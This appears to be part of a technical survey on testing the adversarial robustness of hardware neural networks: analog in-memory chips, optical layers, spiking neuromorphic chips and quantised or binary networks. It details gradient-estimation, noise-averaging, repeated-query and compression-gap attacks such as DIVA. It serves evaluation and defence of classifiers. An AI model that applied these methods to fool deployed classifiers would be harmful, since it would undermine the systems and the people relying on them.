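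The fit finds effective weights, which include some errors from outside the cells. If a column's converter reads everything 5% low, the estimated weights also come out 5% low. This is useful to the attacker, who needs the combined effect of all the errors. The attacker can also capture a constant offset by adding a term to the fit.

Because the effect of wire resistance changes with the input, one set of weights cannot fully describe it. The fitted weights are the best average for the inputs the attacker used, so those inputs should resemble what the network normally sends to that layer. The attacker could record and use the layer's normal inputs, but this would not determine the weight of any input line that never varies.

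### When the internal signals are hidden

Many attackers can see only the scores. They can still estimate a gradient with finite differences, which means changing one input value at a time and measuring the effect on the loss:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x with xᵢ + h) − L(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h

This takes two runs per input value, or 6,144 runs for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. A 20-step attack needs 122,880 runs per image.

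The size of the change, h, is also difficult to choose on a real device. If the input converter has 256 levels, it may not register a change smaller than 1/255. If the gradient entry is 0.02, as in the earlier invented example, a change of 1/255 in each direction would alter the loss by only 0.00016 in total. Run-to-run noise of 0.01 in the loss would hide that difference.

Changing all the values at once takes far fewer measurements. Natural evolution strategies (NES) adds random noise to the whole image, measures the loss, and repeats this many times. It then averages the noise patterns, weighting each by the loss it produced. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, 2021) used 50 patterns for each gradient. But 50 random directions cover little of a 3,072-dimensional space. Even on a device without noise, the estimate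 would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The attacker makes up for this by taking many steps.

The other options are to search without gradients, for example with Square Attack, or to train a substitute network on the device's scores and attack the substitute. The table compares typical requirements for CIFAR-10.

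| Method | Runs on the device |
|---|---|
| Finite differences, one value at a time | 6,144 per gradient, 122,880 per image for 20 steps |
| NES, with the settings of Cappelli and colleagues | 50 per gradient, up to 15,000 per image |
| Square Attack, as in AutoAttack | Up to 5,000 per image |
| Substitute trained on the device's scores | 50,000 once for the whole training set, then only the final test of each image |

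A full run of Square Attack therefore takes fewer device queries than a single finite-difference gradient. Training a substitute model takes about as many queries as eight such gradients. The attacker can then run any number of PGD steps on the substitute in software, but the resulting adversarial examples may transfer poorly to the device.

If the device returns only a label, finite differences are nearly always zero, because a tiny change to the input rarely alters the label. A substitute model can still learn from labels, although each label carries less information than a set of scores.

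### An optical layer with unknown weights

The procedure so far assumes that the attacker knows the weights or can estimate them. To defend against such an attacker, Cappelli and colleagues placed an optical processor inside an image classifier. The processor multiplies its input by a random matrix that nobody, including the processor's owner, has written down.

The processor sends light through a material that scatters it. Its input is a vector x of zeros and ones, and a detector measures the brightness of the light that comes out:

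m = |Ux|²

The matrix U depends on how the material scatters the light. Its entries are complex numbers because light waves have a phase as well as a strength. The statistical distribution of the entries is known, but their individual values are not. Each output value has 8 bits.

Cappelli and colleagues started with VGG-16, a standard classifier that ends in three fully connected layers, and replaced the middle one with the optical processor. Backpropagation could not pass through the processor, so ordinary training was impossible too. They trained the layers above it in the usual way. For the layer just below it, they multiplied the error in the final scores by a fixed random matrix and used the result as a synthetic gradient, which they then backpropagated to the earlier layers. This way of skipping a layer is called direct feedback alignment.

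Cappelli and colleagues attacked the trained network on the real optical processor with 50 steps of PGD. They estimated the gradient through the processor in two ways: with the synthetic gradient from training, and with BPDA, using a smooth function in place of the step that converts the input to zeros and ones and a new random matrix in place of the unknown one. Under PGD, the defended network's accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary VGG-16, and BPDA was no more effective an attack than the synthetic gradient. They concluded that the defence is robust by design against attackers with full access.

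The BPDA test gives little support for that conclusion. A new random matrix has the same statistics as U but is otherwise unrelated to it, so each entry has an even chance of having the wrong sign. Gradients computed with the new matrix would be almost useless whether or not the network had adversarial examples nearby.

A stronger attack would measure U first and use the estimate in the backward pass. Cappelli and colleagues report that someone with direct access to the processor can do this. For a matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, the fastest method they know takes 72 minutes to reach a relative error of 32%, and 19 hours to reach 8%. If the errors are random, an estimate with 32% error still has the right sign for about 90% of the matrix's values.

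The processor in the PGD test was also much smaller, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. According to the scaling rule Cappelli and colleagues give, measuring its matrix would take about 1/360 of the time. That is about 12 seconds for 32% error and a little over three minutes for 8%, if fixed overhead does not dominate at this size. They did not try this attack.

Their best reply is that the owner can change the matrix regularly, for instance by changing the wavelength of the light, and then retrain only the final layers. A matrix with a million inputs and a million outputs would also take about 8 terabytes to store. Both factors could make the attack harder, but the experiments do not test them.

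They also ran three attacks that need only the network's output scores, this time on a simulated processor, with a budget of 8/256 and up to 15,000 queries per image. NES and bandits, a refinement of NES that reuses information from neighbouring pixels and earlier steps, succeeded slightly less often on the defended network than on the ordinary one. Their success rates were 5 and 10 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point lower on CIFAR-100. The parsimonious attack, which searches for a good combination of increases and decreases across blocks of pixels, was much stronger. It succeeded on every image with the ordinary network, and on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images with the defended one.

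Hiding the matrix can't explain the remaining gap because this attack never uses the matrix. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the parts of the defence separately, the conversion to zeros and ones lowered the parsimonious attack's success by 20 points alone and by 40 in combination with the random matrix. The matrix alone had almost no effect. They suggest that the conversion makes the loss harder to search. If a small change to the image leaves every zero and one as it was, the scores don't change and the attacker learns nothing. Adversarial examples may well exist for many of the images on which the attack failed.

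The optical processor does not explain the defended network's resistance to transfer attacks either. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary VGG-16 fooled the defended network less often, with a gain of 15 to 45 points on CIFAR-10, but a network trained with synthetic gradients and no optical layer resisted them even better. This training probably leads the network to rely on different image features than an ordinary VGG-16 does.

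### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have the same problem with derivatives in almost every unit. A spiking neuron adds up its weighted inputs over time in a running total called the membrane potential. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets; otherwise it sends nothing. Neuromorphic chips, which are designed for these networks, save energy because they do little work when there are no spikes.

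Suppose a spiking neuron fires at a threshold of 1.0 and its potential is 0.90. An extra input of 0.05 has no effect on the output, while an extra 0.12 produces a whole spike. The derivative of the output with respect to the potential is zero except at the threshold, where it is undefined. For the backward pass, researchers replace this derivative with a curve that peaks at the threshold, called a surrogate gradient. If the curve is a triangle with a height of 1 at the threshold that falls to 0 at a distance of 0.5, the neuron at 0.90 has a derivative of 0.8, and one at 0.30 has a derivative of 0. The attack therefore concentrates on neurons that a small change could cause to fire. Because the potential carries over from one time step to the next, the software also has to backpropagate through every step.

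Using a surrogate curve to compute gradients through spikes is a form of BPDA, and the choice of curve affects how well the attack works. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack by Liang and colleagues whose surrogate was a very narrow peak, so most neurons received no gradient and the attack needed extra tricks to work at all.

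*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that neurons close to their firing threshold limit a network's robustness because small disturbances can change whether they fire. Its training method makes gradients sparser and firing partly random, and the paper reports much better robustness. Both changes also make gradients harder for an attacker to use, so a defence like this also needs testing with gradient-free attacks and attacks that average over the noise.

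The input is often made of spikes too. An event camera reports only changes in brightness, each with a time, a position and a direction (brighter or darker). Software divides time into short intervals and records whether each pixel produced an event in each interval. An attacker can add or remove an event but cannot change one slightly, so researchers measure the attack by the number of events added or removed instead of by ε.

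Büchel and colleagues developed SpikeFool, an attack for this kind of input. It repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would reach the decision boundary, confines it to a few events, and rounds the result to whole events. Close to the boundary, the estimated change became so small that no neuron crossed its threshold, so the attack stalled and succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 recordings of handwritten digits. Setting a minimum size for each step raised the success rate above 99%, which showed that the first result would have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

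They then tried the attack on SynSense's Speck2b chip, using recordings of hand gestures. They computed the changes in simulation and replayed them on the chip, so this tested transfer from a simulator, not a hardware-in-the-loop attack. On 777 recordings, the attack succeeded 88.05% of the time on the chip and 93.28% in simulation. Successful attacks changed a median of 903 spikes, which increased the number of spikes in the recordings by about 9.3%.

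The small gap is understandable because Speck2b is digital and has no programming errors or drift. It still differs from the simulation because it uses 8-bit weights, has no fixed time steps, sometimes handles events in a slightly different order, and drops some when too many arrive at once. The researchers also left out the few event removals the attack called for. An attack that used the chip's own responses might have closed the gap.

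The 88% figure was not measured at a fixed budget, because SpikeFool keeps adding events until it succeeds or gives up. A success rate measured this way can hide nearly all of an improvement in robustness. When Büchel and colleagues tested adversarial training in simulation, the attack's success rate on their most strongly trained network fell only from 98.19% to 95.46%, but the median number of changed events tripled, from 438 to 1,316.

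Changing individual events in a recording requires control of the camera's output. A patch of flickering light in front of the camera would be more practical, so Büchel and colleagues also computed patches that work on any recording and push the network towards a chosen gesture. Most worked about as well on the chip as in simulation, but the patch for "arm roll" succeeded 63.6% of the time in simulation and 5.0% on the chip, because it produced a burst of events at the start that the chip could not process in time. The researchers suggest limiting the number of events in a patch. For comparison, random patches on the chip produced "right hand wave" 76.8% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the computed patch. They never produced "right hand clockwise", for which the computed patch succeeded 81.3% of the time.

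More recent attacks handle the all-or-nothing input in different ways. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, combine straight-through gradients with Gumbel-Softmax, which temporarily replaces the choice between an event and no event with a smooth one. They present one attack that tailors its changes to each input and another that produces a reusable patch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, keep every event and change only when it occurs. On gesture recordings, they report a success rate above 90% while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. Such attacks could be harder to transfer to a chip like Speck2b, which can itself reorder events.

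Attackers can also target the energy use of spiking hardware, which grows with the number of spikes. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026), altered inputs raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while the predicted label stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs. These attacks do not affect robust accuracy, and the energy figures are estimates based on a published energy per operation for Intel's Loihi chip, not measurements on the chip. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also list a September 2026 conference paper of theirs that demonstrates adversarial attacks on Loihi, a second neuromorphic chip in addition to the one Büchel and colleagues tested.

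## Attacking a device whose output changes from run to run

The hardware-in-the-loop attack described so far takes each gradient from a single run of the device. On an analog chip, read noise changes the gradient from run to run, even for the same image, and can easily flip the gradient signs that PGD relies on. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over the noise, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

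### Averaging over noise

Let n stand for the noise in one run and L(x, n) for the loss on that run. The attacker can't choose n, so they try to raise the average loss over many runs. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes for randomised classifiers, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With K runs, the attacker can therefore use the estimate

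∇ₓE[L(x, n)] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(x, nₖ)

where E is the average over the noise. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Send the current image through the device K times, and record the scores and the input to every layer on each run.
2. Backpropagate each run separately through the software copy of the network.
3. Average the K gradients.
4. Move the image by one PGD step, using the signs of the average, and project it back into the budget.

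After the last step, the attacker tests the final image on new runs.

Averaging the recorded values first and backpropagating once takes less computation but gives a different gradient. Suppose a unit's values before the ReLU are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.04 on three runs. The unit is on in two of them, so the averaged gradient includes two thirds of its effect. The mean value is 0.01, so a single backward pass would include its full effect.

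Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 1 and each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the wrong sign whenever the noise is below −1, which happens 37% of the time. Averaging K independent runs divides the noise's standard deviation by √K.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation left | Wrong sign | Strength of one attack step | Two such averages agree on the sign |
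|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 37% | 26% | 53% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 62% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 9% | 82% | 83% |
| 64 | 0.375 | 0.4% | 99% | 99% |

The fourth column assumes that all inputs matter equally, so each wrong sign reduces the attack's effect by twice that input's contribution, as in the earlier example. An attacker can measure the last column without knowing the true gradient. If two separate averages disagree on many signs, the attack needs more runs.

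PGD also averages out some of the noise, because each small step has new noise. Suppose the gradient stays the same throughout a long attack and each step is a quarter of the budget. With one run per step, a pixel ends up on average about two thirds of the way to the correct limit, even though 37% of its moves go the wrong way. With 16 runs per step, it ends up 97% of the way there on average.

Averaging reduces only random errors. If the attacker's software copy has the wrong weights or a poor substitute for a rounding step, more runs make the gradient estimate more precise but don't correct the resulting error.

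### How many runs an attack needs

Attacks on software defences that add random noise give a rough guide. *DRIFT* (2025), named after such a defence and not after conductance drift, compares PGD with 5, 10 and 20 runs per step. Robust accuracy fell with each increase in runs, at every budget. Going from 5 to 20 runs lowered it by 5.8 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 runs lowered it by 6.3 points, so more runs might well have lowered it further.

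In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) attacked RobustNet, which adds random noise before every convolutional layer. Averaging over ten runs lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further runs helped less and less. They concluded that the noise still hid useful gradients, so a result that has levelled off isn't necessarily the network's true robust accuracy. An attack that used only labels and searched along the decision boundary also failed, because the boundary moved at random.

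Averaging sometimes makes no difference. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that an attack with averaging was no stronger than ordinary PGD against the paper's defence. This could happen if the noise barely disturbs the gradient, or if PGD's own steps average out most of the noise.

There is no standard number of runs. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) used 80 runs per step, and the three noisy networks it compared on CIFAR-10 kept between 48.65% and 53.34% accuracy. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the typical number but needed about 150 runs to judge reliably how its own defence classified an image on average. An attacker may therefore need more runs to check an adversarial example than to compute each gradient.

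### Slow hardware and drift

A 40-step attack with 64 runs per step needs 2,560 runs per image, or 2.56 million for 1,000 images. At one millisecond per run, that takes 43 minutes. On a laboratory setup that needs 0.1 seconds per run, it takes three days. A chip that can process several inputs at once can overlap the runs within a step, but the steps must still run one after another. Lammie and colleagues limited their hardware-in-the-loop attacks to 1,000 of the 10,000 test images because the attacks were slow and exposed to drift.

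Averaging can't remove drift, because the runs in a batch all take place at nearly the same time after programming. The tester can reduce drift during the attack by starting later. Under the drift model used earlier, in which a cell loses 23% of its conductance in the first hour, the loss over any period depends on the time since programming at the end of the period divided by the time since programming at the start. The cells lose another 19% during a three-day attack that starts one hour after programming, but only about 0.5% if it starts after 30 days. Results from the later attack are easier to interpret, although they describe a chip that has already drifted for a month.

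The order of the images matters too. If the three-day attack handles one image at a time, each image takes about four minutes, and the chip barely changes during that time. But the chip is three days older for the last image than for the first. Attacking all the images in parallel removes this difference, but then every attack lasts three days, and its early steps may no longer suit the chip by the end. In either case, the tester should run all the finished images again at the end, together with the originals.

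Some noise changes too slowly for a quick batch of runs to average it out. Phase-change cells have such noise, including random jumps between conductance levels. Suppose that 1 of the noise variance of 9 in the example above comes from slow noise that stays constant during a batch. The variance of a 64-run average is then 1 + 8/64 = 1.125, and the sign is wrong 17% of the time instead of 0.4%. Two averages taken in quick succession would share the slow noise and agree too often, so the attacker should compare averages taken some time apart.

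### One chip or many simulated chips

An attacker can also average over chips. In the earlier notation, a device computes F(x; e, t, n), where e is its fixed errors and n is the noise of one run. Averaging over runs of one chip keeps e the same and gives an attack on that chip. To find inputs that fool a typical chip, including chips they have never seen, the attacker can average over many simulated chips, each with a new e.

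An attack that averages over runs of one device and an attack that averages over simulated chips can move the same input in opposite directions. The third weight of the four-weight classifier was 0.25 in the ideal model and −0.05 on the device. Averaging over runs of the device shows that the weight is negative, so the attacker raises the third input. Averaging over simulated chips, with errors centred on zero, gives a weight of about 0.25, so the attacker lowers the input. Lowering it works slightly worse against this device but better against most others.

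If a linear classifier's weight errors average to zero across chips, averaging over chips gives back the ideal weights, so the attack is the same as one crafted in software with those weights. The two attacks can differ in a deep network, because the errors pass through nonlinear layers and some, such as the loss along the wires, always go in one direction. A tester can check whether the simulation helped by trying both attacks on chips that were not used to build either one.

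An attack built on one chip can be much less effective on another. In the chip-to-chip test from *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, the adversarial examples reduced accuracy to 0% on the simulated chip used to build them, but left the target with about 64% or 86% accuracy. Each chip's network was retrained separately, so the networks differed more than copies of a single network would. The study also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose minimal changes transfer poorly. An attacker who averaged over several chips and pushed the images further past the decision boundary might do much better, but the study didn't test this.

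*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that averages over simulated hardware variation to reconstruct typical inputs of a class from a network's responses. Shifts in the neurons' firing thresholds made the reconstructions up to 51.8% more similar to real images, while noise in the weights made them less similar. Hardware variation therefore doesn't always hinder an attacker who averages over it, although the study didn't test adversarial examples.

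### Exploiting the errors of one chip

Lv, Li and colleagues (2021), in *VADER*, took the opposite approach by designing an attack around one chip's fixed errors. The group's later paper, *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, describes the method. The attacker measures which memory cells differ from their intended values, then computes the gradient with those errors (g′) and without them (g). Starting from an ordinary PGD example, the attacker finds the pixel where the difference g′ − g is largest and moves it in the direction of that difference. The attacker changes further pixels, up to ten, until the network mislabels the image.

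VADER achieved its nearly 100% success rate on simulated memory, against adversarially trained networks that mostly resisted PGD. A version that used the ideal gradient g to choose and change the extra pixels did only slightly better than PGD, so knowing the chip's errors evidently helped. However, the published algorithm limits the number of extra pixels but not how much each one changes, so the results don't give robust accuracy at a stated ε.

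The paper also doesn't compare VADER with PGD that uses g′ directly, which is the more obvious hardware-aware attack. In the four-weight example, the difference is largest for the third input, which has the smallest weight on the device, so changing it barely affects the device's score. The difference is large for inputs that affect the device and the ideal model differently, and these aren't necessarily the ones where a change does the most damage.

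Even without VADER, the simulated hardware looked less robust than the ideal model, correctly classifying 30.90% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 compared with the ideal model's 49.68%. The paper attributes the gap to variation between the cells. But the hardware network had also been trained to tolerate that variation, and it was more accurate on ordinary images (91.13% compared with 85.11%). The extra training may have undone some of the adversarial training.

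The paper's second attack, EFI, changes stored weights so that the network mislabels one chosen image. It builds on errors already in the chip, so it had to change only 20 weights on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 1,000 for an earlier method. EFI alters the network rather than the input, so its success does not measure robust accuracy.

### Submitting the same input again

If a device's outputs are random, an attacker can also simply submit the same input until the device gets it wrong. This requires seeing only the label, not gradients or scores. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If the device labels an image correctly with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it is right N times in a row is p^N. This falls to 0.35 after ten tries when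 p = 0.9, and to 0.37 after 100 tries when p = 0.99.

Repeating an input doesn't help an attacker against a deterministic classifier. Suppose the probability p of a correct output is 0.9 for every image. If the classifier reuses a single draw of noise, it gets about 90% of the images right however many times the attacker tries. If it draws new noise on every run, it still gets about 90% right on the first try, but it gets only about 35% right on all of the first ten tries.

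Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attempts against randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their labels. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the random version was less robust under repeated attempts than a version with a fixed random seed, which uses the same noise every time. The test images had no adversarial changes, so repetition alone caused the errors.

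### Does randomness help against a single attempt?

Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against random and fixed-seed versions of three defences. The two versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once about five copies voted. The two versions were nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then cleans the image with an energy-based model. The researchers concluded that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, and that all three defences get their robustness from something else.

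The results for the third defence, DiffPure, fit that conclusion less well. DiffPure adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise but 67% with a single seed. Accuracy recovered to 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds, and matched the random version with three. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the single-seed version kept 76% of the original robustness, but the drop of 21 percentage points shows that randomness affected the result.

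It may have done so mainly by disrupting the attack. Two known noise patterns add little unpredictability, because an attacker can compute the gradient for each and average them exactly. Some of the 16-point recovery may be real, since it is harder to find a change that fools the network under both patterns than under one. But such a large gain from one extra seed suggests that the attack made poor use of the information available to the attacker.

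Later evaluations found DiffPure much less robust than first reported. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites an original robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 46.84% under PGD with exact gradients and averaging over noise, and to 16.8% in an evaluation that controlled the randomness. Liu and Wei argue that averaging can't fully remove the gradient masking because the best attack direction differs from one noise pattern to another. In their measurements, the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned image as small changes to the input did.

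An attacker who can't predict the noise can't achieve the 16.8% result on a single attempt, so randomness can provide some protection. But much of DiffPure's apparent robustness disappears once the noise is known, and repeated attempts would weaken what remains.

Another reason Lucas and colleagues prefer deterministic defences is that they are easier to check. Their checking method picks between one and six directions in the space of possible images, tries a grid of points within the budget, and compares the results with those of PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On a network whose defence was known to mask gradients, PGD with 20 restarts found them for 91% of such images, the grid for 95%, and a single run of PGD for only 63%.

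Randomness hinders attacks that can only query the model. Randomised smoothing also needs it, because the method loses its mathematical guarantee if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it.

### What this means for a noisy chip

The owner of a chip can't set a seed for its read noise or switch it off. The argument about repeated attempts therefore applies if p is below 1 and the noise changes between attempts. Noise that changes slowly makes quick repeats less effective, but the attacker can wait longer between attempts. To measure the risk, a tester runs each finished adversarial example many times and counts the errors.

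Repetition also makes an imperfect attack more dangerous. Suppose PGD lowers p for an image from 0.999 to 0.6. The device will probably still classify the image correctly on a single attempt, but the chance that it does so on all of ten independent attempts is 0.6%.

The owner can respond by running each input several times and taking a majority vote. With p = 0.9, a vote over five runs is right 99.1% of the time and has a 92% chance of surviving ten attempts, compared with 35% for a single run per input. Voting uses about five times as much energy for each classification, and if the attacker can push p below one half, the vote is wrong more often than a single run.

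The fixed-seed comparison is possible only in a simulator, which can reuse the same read noise on every run. A real chip's programming errors act somewhat like a fixed seed, and an attacker who can measure them can treat them as part of a deterministic network. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, attacks succeeded about as often under fixed noise as under run-to-run noise of similar size, which suggests that redrawing the noise on each run added little robustness.

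Only a test on a particular chip can show whether its read noise protects it against a single attempt. The noise may be much weaker than DiffPure's, and if so, averaging should work better. The tester can repeat the attack with 1, 4, 16 and 64 runs per step and check whether accuracy is still falling at 64. The grid search also works on a chip if the tester repeats the measurement at every point. A two-dimensional grid with 51 points per side and 20 runs per point takes 52,020 runs for each image, about 20 times as many as the PGD attack with 64 runs per step.

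## Testing low-precision and approximate digital chips

A digital chip normally gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker has no noise to average out. Anyone who knows the chip's rounding rules can also simulate it exactly in software. These chips are difficult to test mainly because they can make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

Designers accept errors in digital chips to save energy. Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, sort the methods for doing this into three families: skipping some calculations, storing numbers in fewer bits, and simplifying the arithmetic circuits until they sometimes give wrong answers. Researchers have claimed that the last two also make networks more robust.

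### Rounding to four bits

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of levels. A chip can store the 16 levels of a 4-bit weight as whole numbers from −8 to 7, along with a scale factor that converts them back. With a scale of 0.15, the weights of the four-input classifier become

0.5 / 0.15 = 3.33, stored as 3
−1.0 / 0.15 = −6.67, stored as −7
0.25 / 0.15 = 1.67, stored as 2
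0.75 / 0.15 = 5, stored as 5

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the chip stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 15, in steps of 1/15. The input (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (6, 8, 9, 3), where the second value rounds up from exactly 7.5. The chip multiplies the whole numbers and applies both scales at the end:

3 × 6 − 7 × 8 + 2 × 9 + 5 × 3 = −5
margin = −5 × 0.15 × (1/15) + 0.20 = 0.15

The ideal model's margin is 0.20.

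Rounding the weights happens once, before deployment, and leaves an ordinary network with slightly different weights, so it does not harm the gradient. Rounding the inputs, or the activations passed between layers, happens on every run and turns the output into a step function. For example, the first input is rounded to level 6 until it falls below 5.5/15, or about 0.367. Lowering it from 0.40 to 0.38 does not change the margin, so its gradient entry is exactly zero. The entries for the third and fourth inputs are also zero. The second input is exactly on the boundary between two levels, so its derivative is undefined, but raising it slightly, as an attacker would, does not change the margin either.

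An attacker can recover the signs of the weights with a straight-through gradient, which treats the rounding step as the identity function. The table shows the results of moving every input by ε in the direction this gradient gives.

| Budget ε | Margin, ideal model | Margin, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 0.025 | −0.02 |

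The smallest change has no effect on the 4-bit model, but the model fails at ε = 0.07, where the ideal model is still correct. Full-sized networks can behave similarly. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments by Lin and colleagues in which quantised networks were more robust than the originals at small perturbation budgets and less robust at large ones.

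### Binary networks that only looked robust

The most extreme form of quantisation leaves one bit per weight, so every weight is +1 or −1. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attacked such networks with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and found them far more robust than floating-point networks. They suspected gradient masking and ran several checks for it.

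Extra PGD steps did not improve the attack. Adversarial examples built on a floating-point network also lowered the binary network's accuracy more than examples built on the binary network itself, which should not happen if its gradients are useful. The binary network passed a third check because its accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute that fall to PGD's random starting point, which changes the image without using a gradient.

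They traced the problem to how signals pass through layers of binary weights, which can make the network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes.

Their remedy is to multiply all the scores by a positive constant β before computing the loss. This never changes a label. The gradient with respect to the image becomes

β (p(β) − y) J

where p(β) is the list of class probabilities after scaling, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input values. If β is too large, p(β) − y vanishes, and if β is zero, the whole expression does.

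Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing β. The simpler one starts with 1 divided by the average singular value of J, an average that measures how strongly the network stretches small changes to the image. It then limits β so that the probability of the correct class stays at least 0.01 below 1. For a three-class network with scores of 50, 30 and 10, the limit is about 0.13, which lowers that probability from almost exactly 1 to about 0.93. The other method searches for the β at which the gradient responds most strongly to a small change in the image.

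The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last column uses the first method.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, floating point | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, floating point | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
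| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

The last network's true robust accuracy is practically zero, but a tester who relied on ordinary PGD would have measured 78%, and 59% even with 20 restarts.

Standard attacks would have revealed part of this problem. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights, PGD with the DLR loss, which cancels the scale of the scores, also reduced accuracy to 0.00%. When the activations were binary too, accuracy was 4.57% under that attack, 6.32% under Auto-PGD and 21.45% under Square Attack. Although Square Attack avoids the gradient problem, it would still have considerably overstated this network's robustness.

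Adversarially trained networks ranked differently. Under the scaled attack, the floating-point ResNet-18 kept about 47% accuracy, and three binary versions kept between 39% and 42%. Binarisation therefore seems to have reduced robustness somewhat, at least with these training methods.

Low precision does not always mask gradients. Binary networks for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers in floating point and add scale factors to the layers between. Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against these networks, so a tester can't judge from the number of bits alone whether the gradients are trustworthy.

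### Fooling the deployed model but not the original

A company that puts one network on many kinds of phone may maintain thousands of compressed versions of it. Hao and colleagues point out that operators typically validate and debug only the original. Their attack, DIVA, exploits this by searching for an image that the compressed model gets wrong and the original gets right.

The attack runs PGD on a loss that combines the two models:

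loss = p_original(y) − c · p_compressed(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Raising the loss keeps the original model confident in the correct label and makes the compressed model less confident in it. The constant c sets the balance between these two aims and is normally 1.

This works only if the models disagree on some inputs, and they disagree more often than you would expect from their accuracies. An 8-bit version of ResNet50 scored 70.1% on ImageNet images and the original scored 72.1%, but on 8.1% of the images one model was right and the other wrong.

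Hao and colleagues tested three architectures on sets of 3,000 images that all the models classified correctly. The attack budget was 8/255, with 20 steps of 1/255. The next table gives the results for 8-bit models as percentages, with ranges across the architectures.

| Attack | Compressed model wrong | Compressed model wrong and original right |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the compressed model | 98.4–98.7 | 30.2–50.9 |
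| DIVA | 95.1–97.0 | 92.3–97.0 |

DIVA's inputs fool the compressed model while the original network still labels them correctly. Against the compressed model alone, DIVA is slightly weaker than PGD, so it is the wrong attack for measuring robust accuracy. It matters to testers because it shows that someone who replays suspicious inputs on the original network and sees correct labels has learned almost nothing about the device.

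An attacker without the original model can train a stand-in for it on the compressed model's outputs. With this stand-in, DIVA succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2% of images. With stand-ins for both models, it succeeded on 30.3% to 77.2%. DIVA also had a success rate of at least 97.8% on pruned networks, in which the designer has set unimportant weights to zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from retraining. Hao and colleagues trained the 8-bit models for two further epochs with simulated rounding, which changed the weights more than rounding alone would have. Training for more epochs increased the disagreement between the two models without improving accuracy.

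Adversarial training made DIVA much less effective. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, with c = 5, only 12.8% of DIVA's images fooled the 8-bit model but not the original, compared with 10.5% of PGD's. The researchers suggest that this training leaves less space between the two models' decision boundaries.

They also ran a face-recognition network in TensorFlow Lite, a package for phones and other small devices, on an ARM processor like those in phones. TensorFlow Lite provides no gradients, so they took gradients from the version of the network used in training, which imitates the rounding, and ran the finished images on the 8-bit model. DIVA succeeded on 98% of images, although the two models' ordinary accuracies were 99.4% and 99.0%. Gradients from a close software copy were evidently good enough for this attack.

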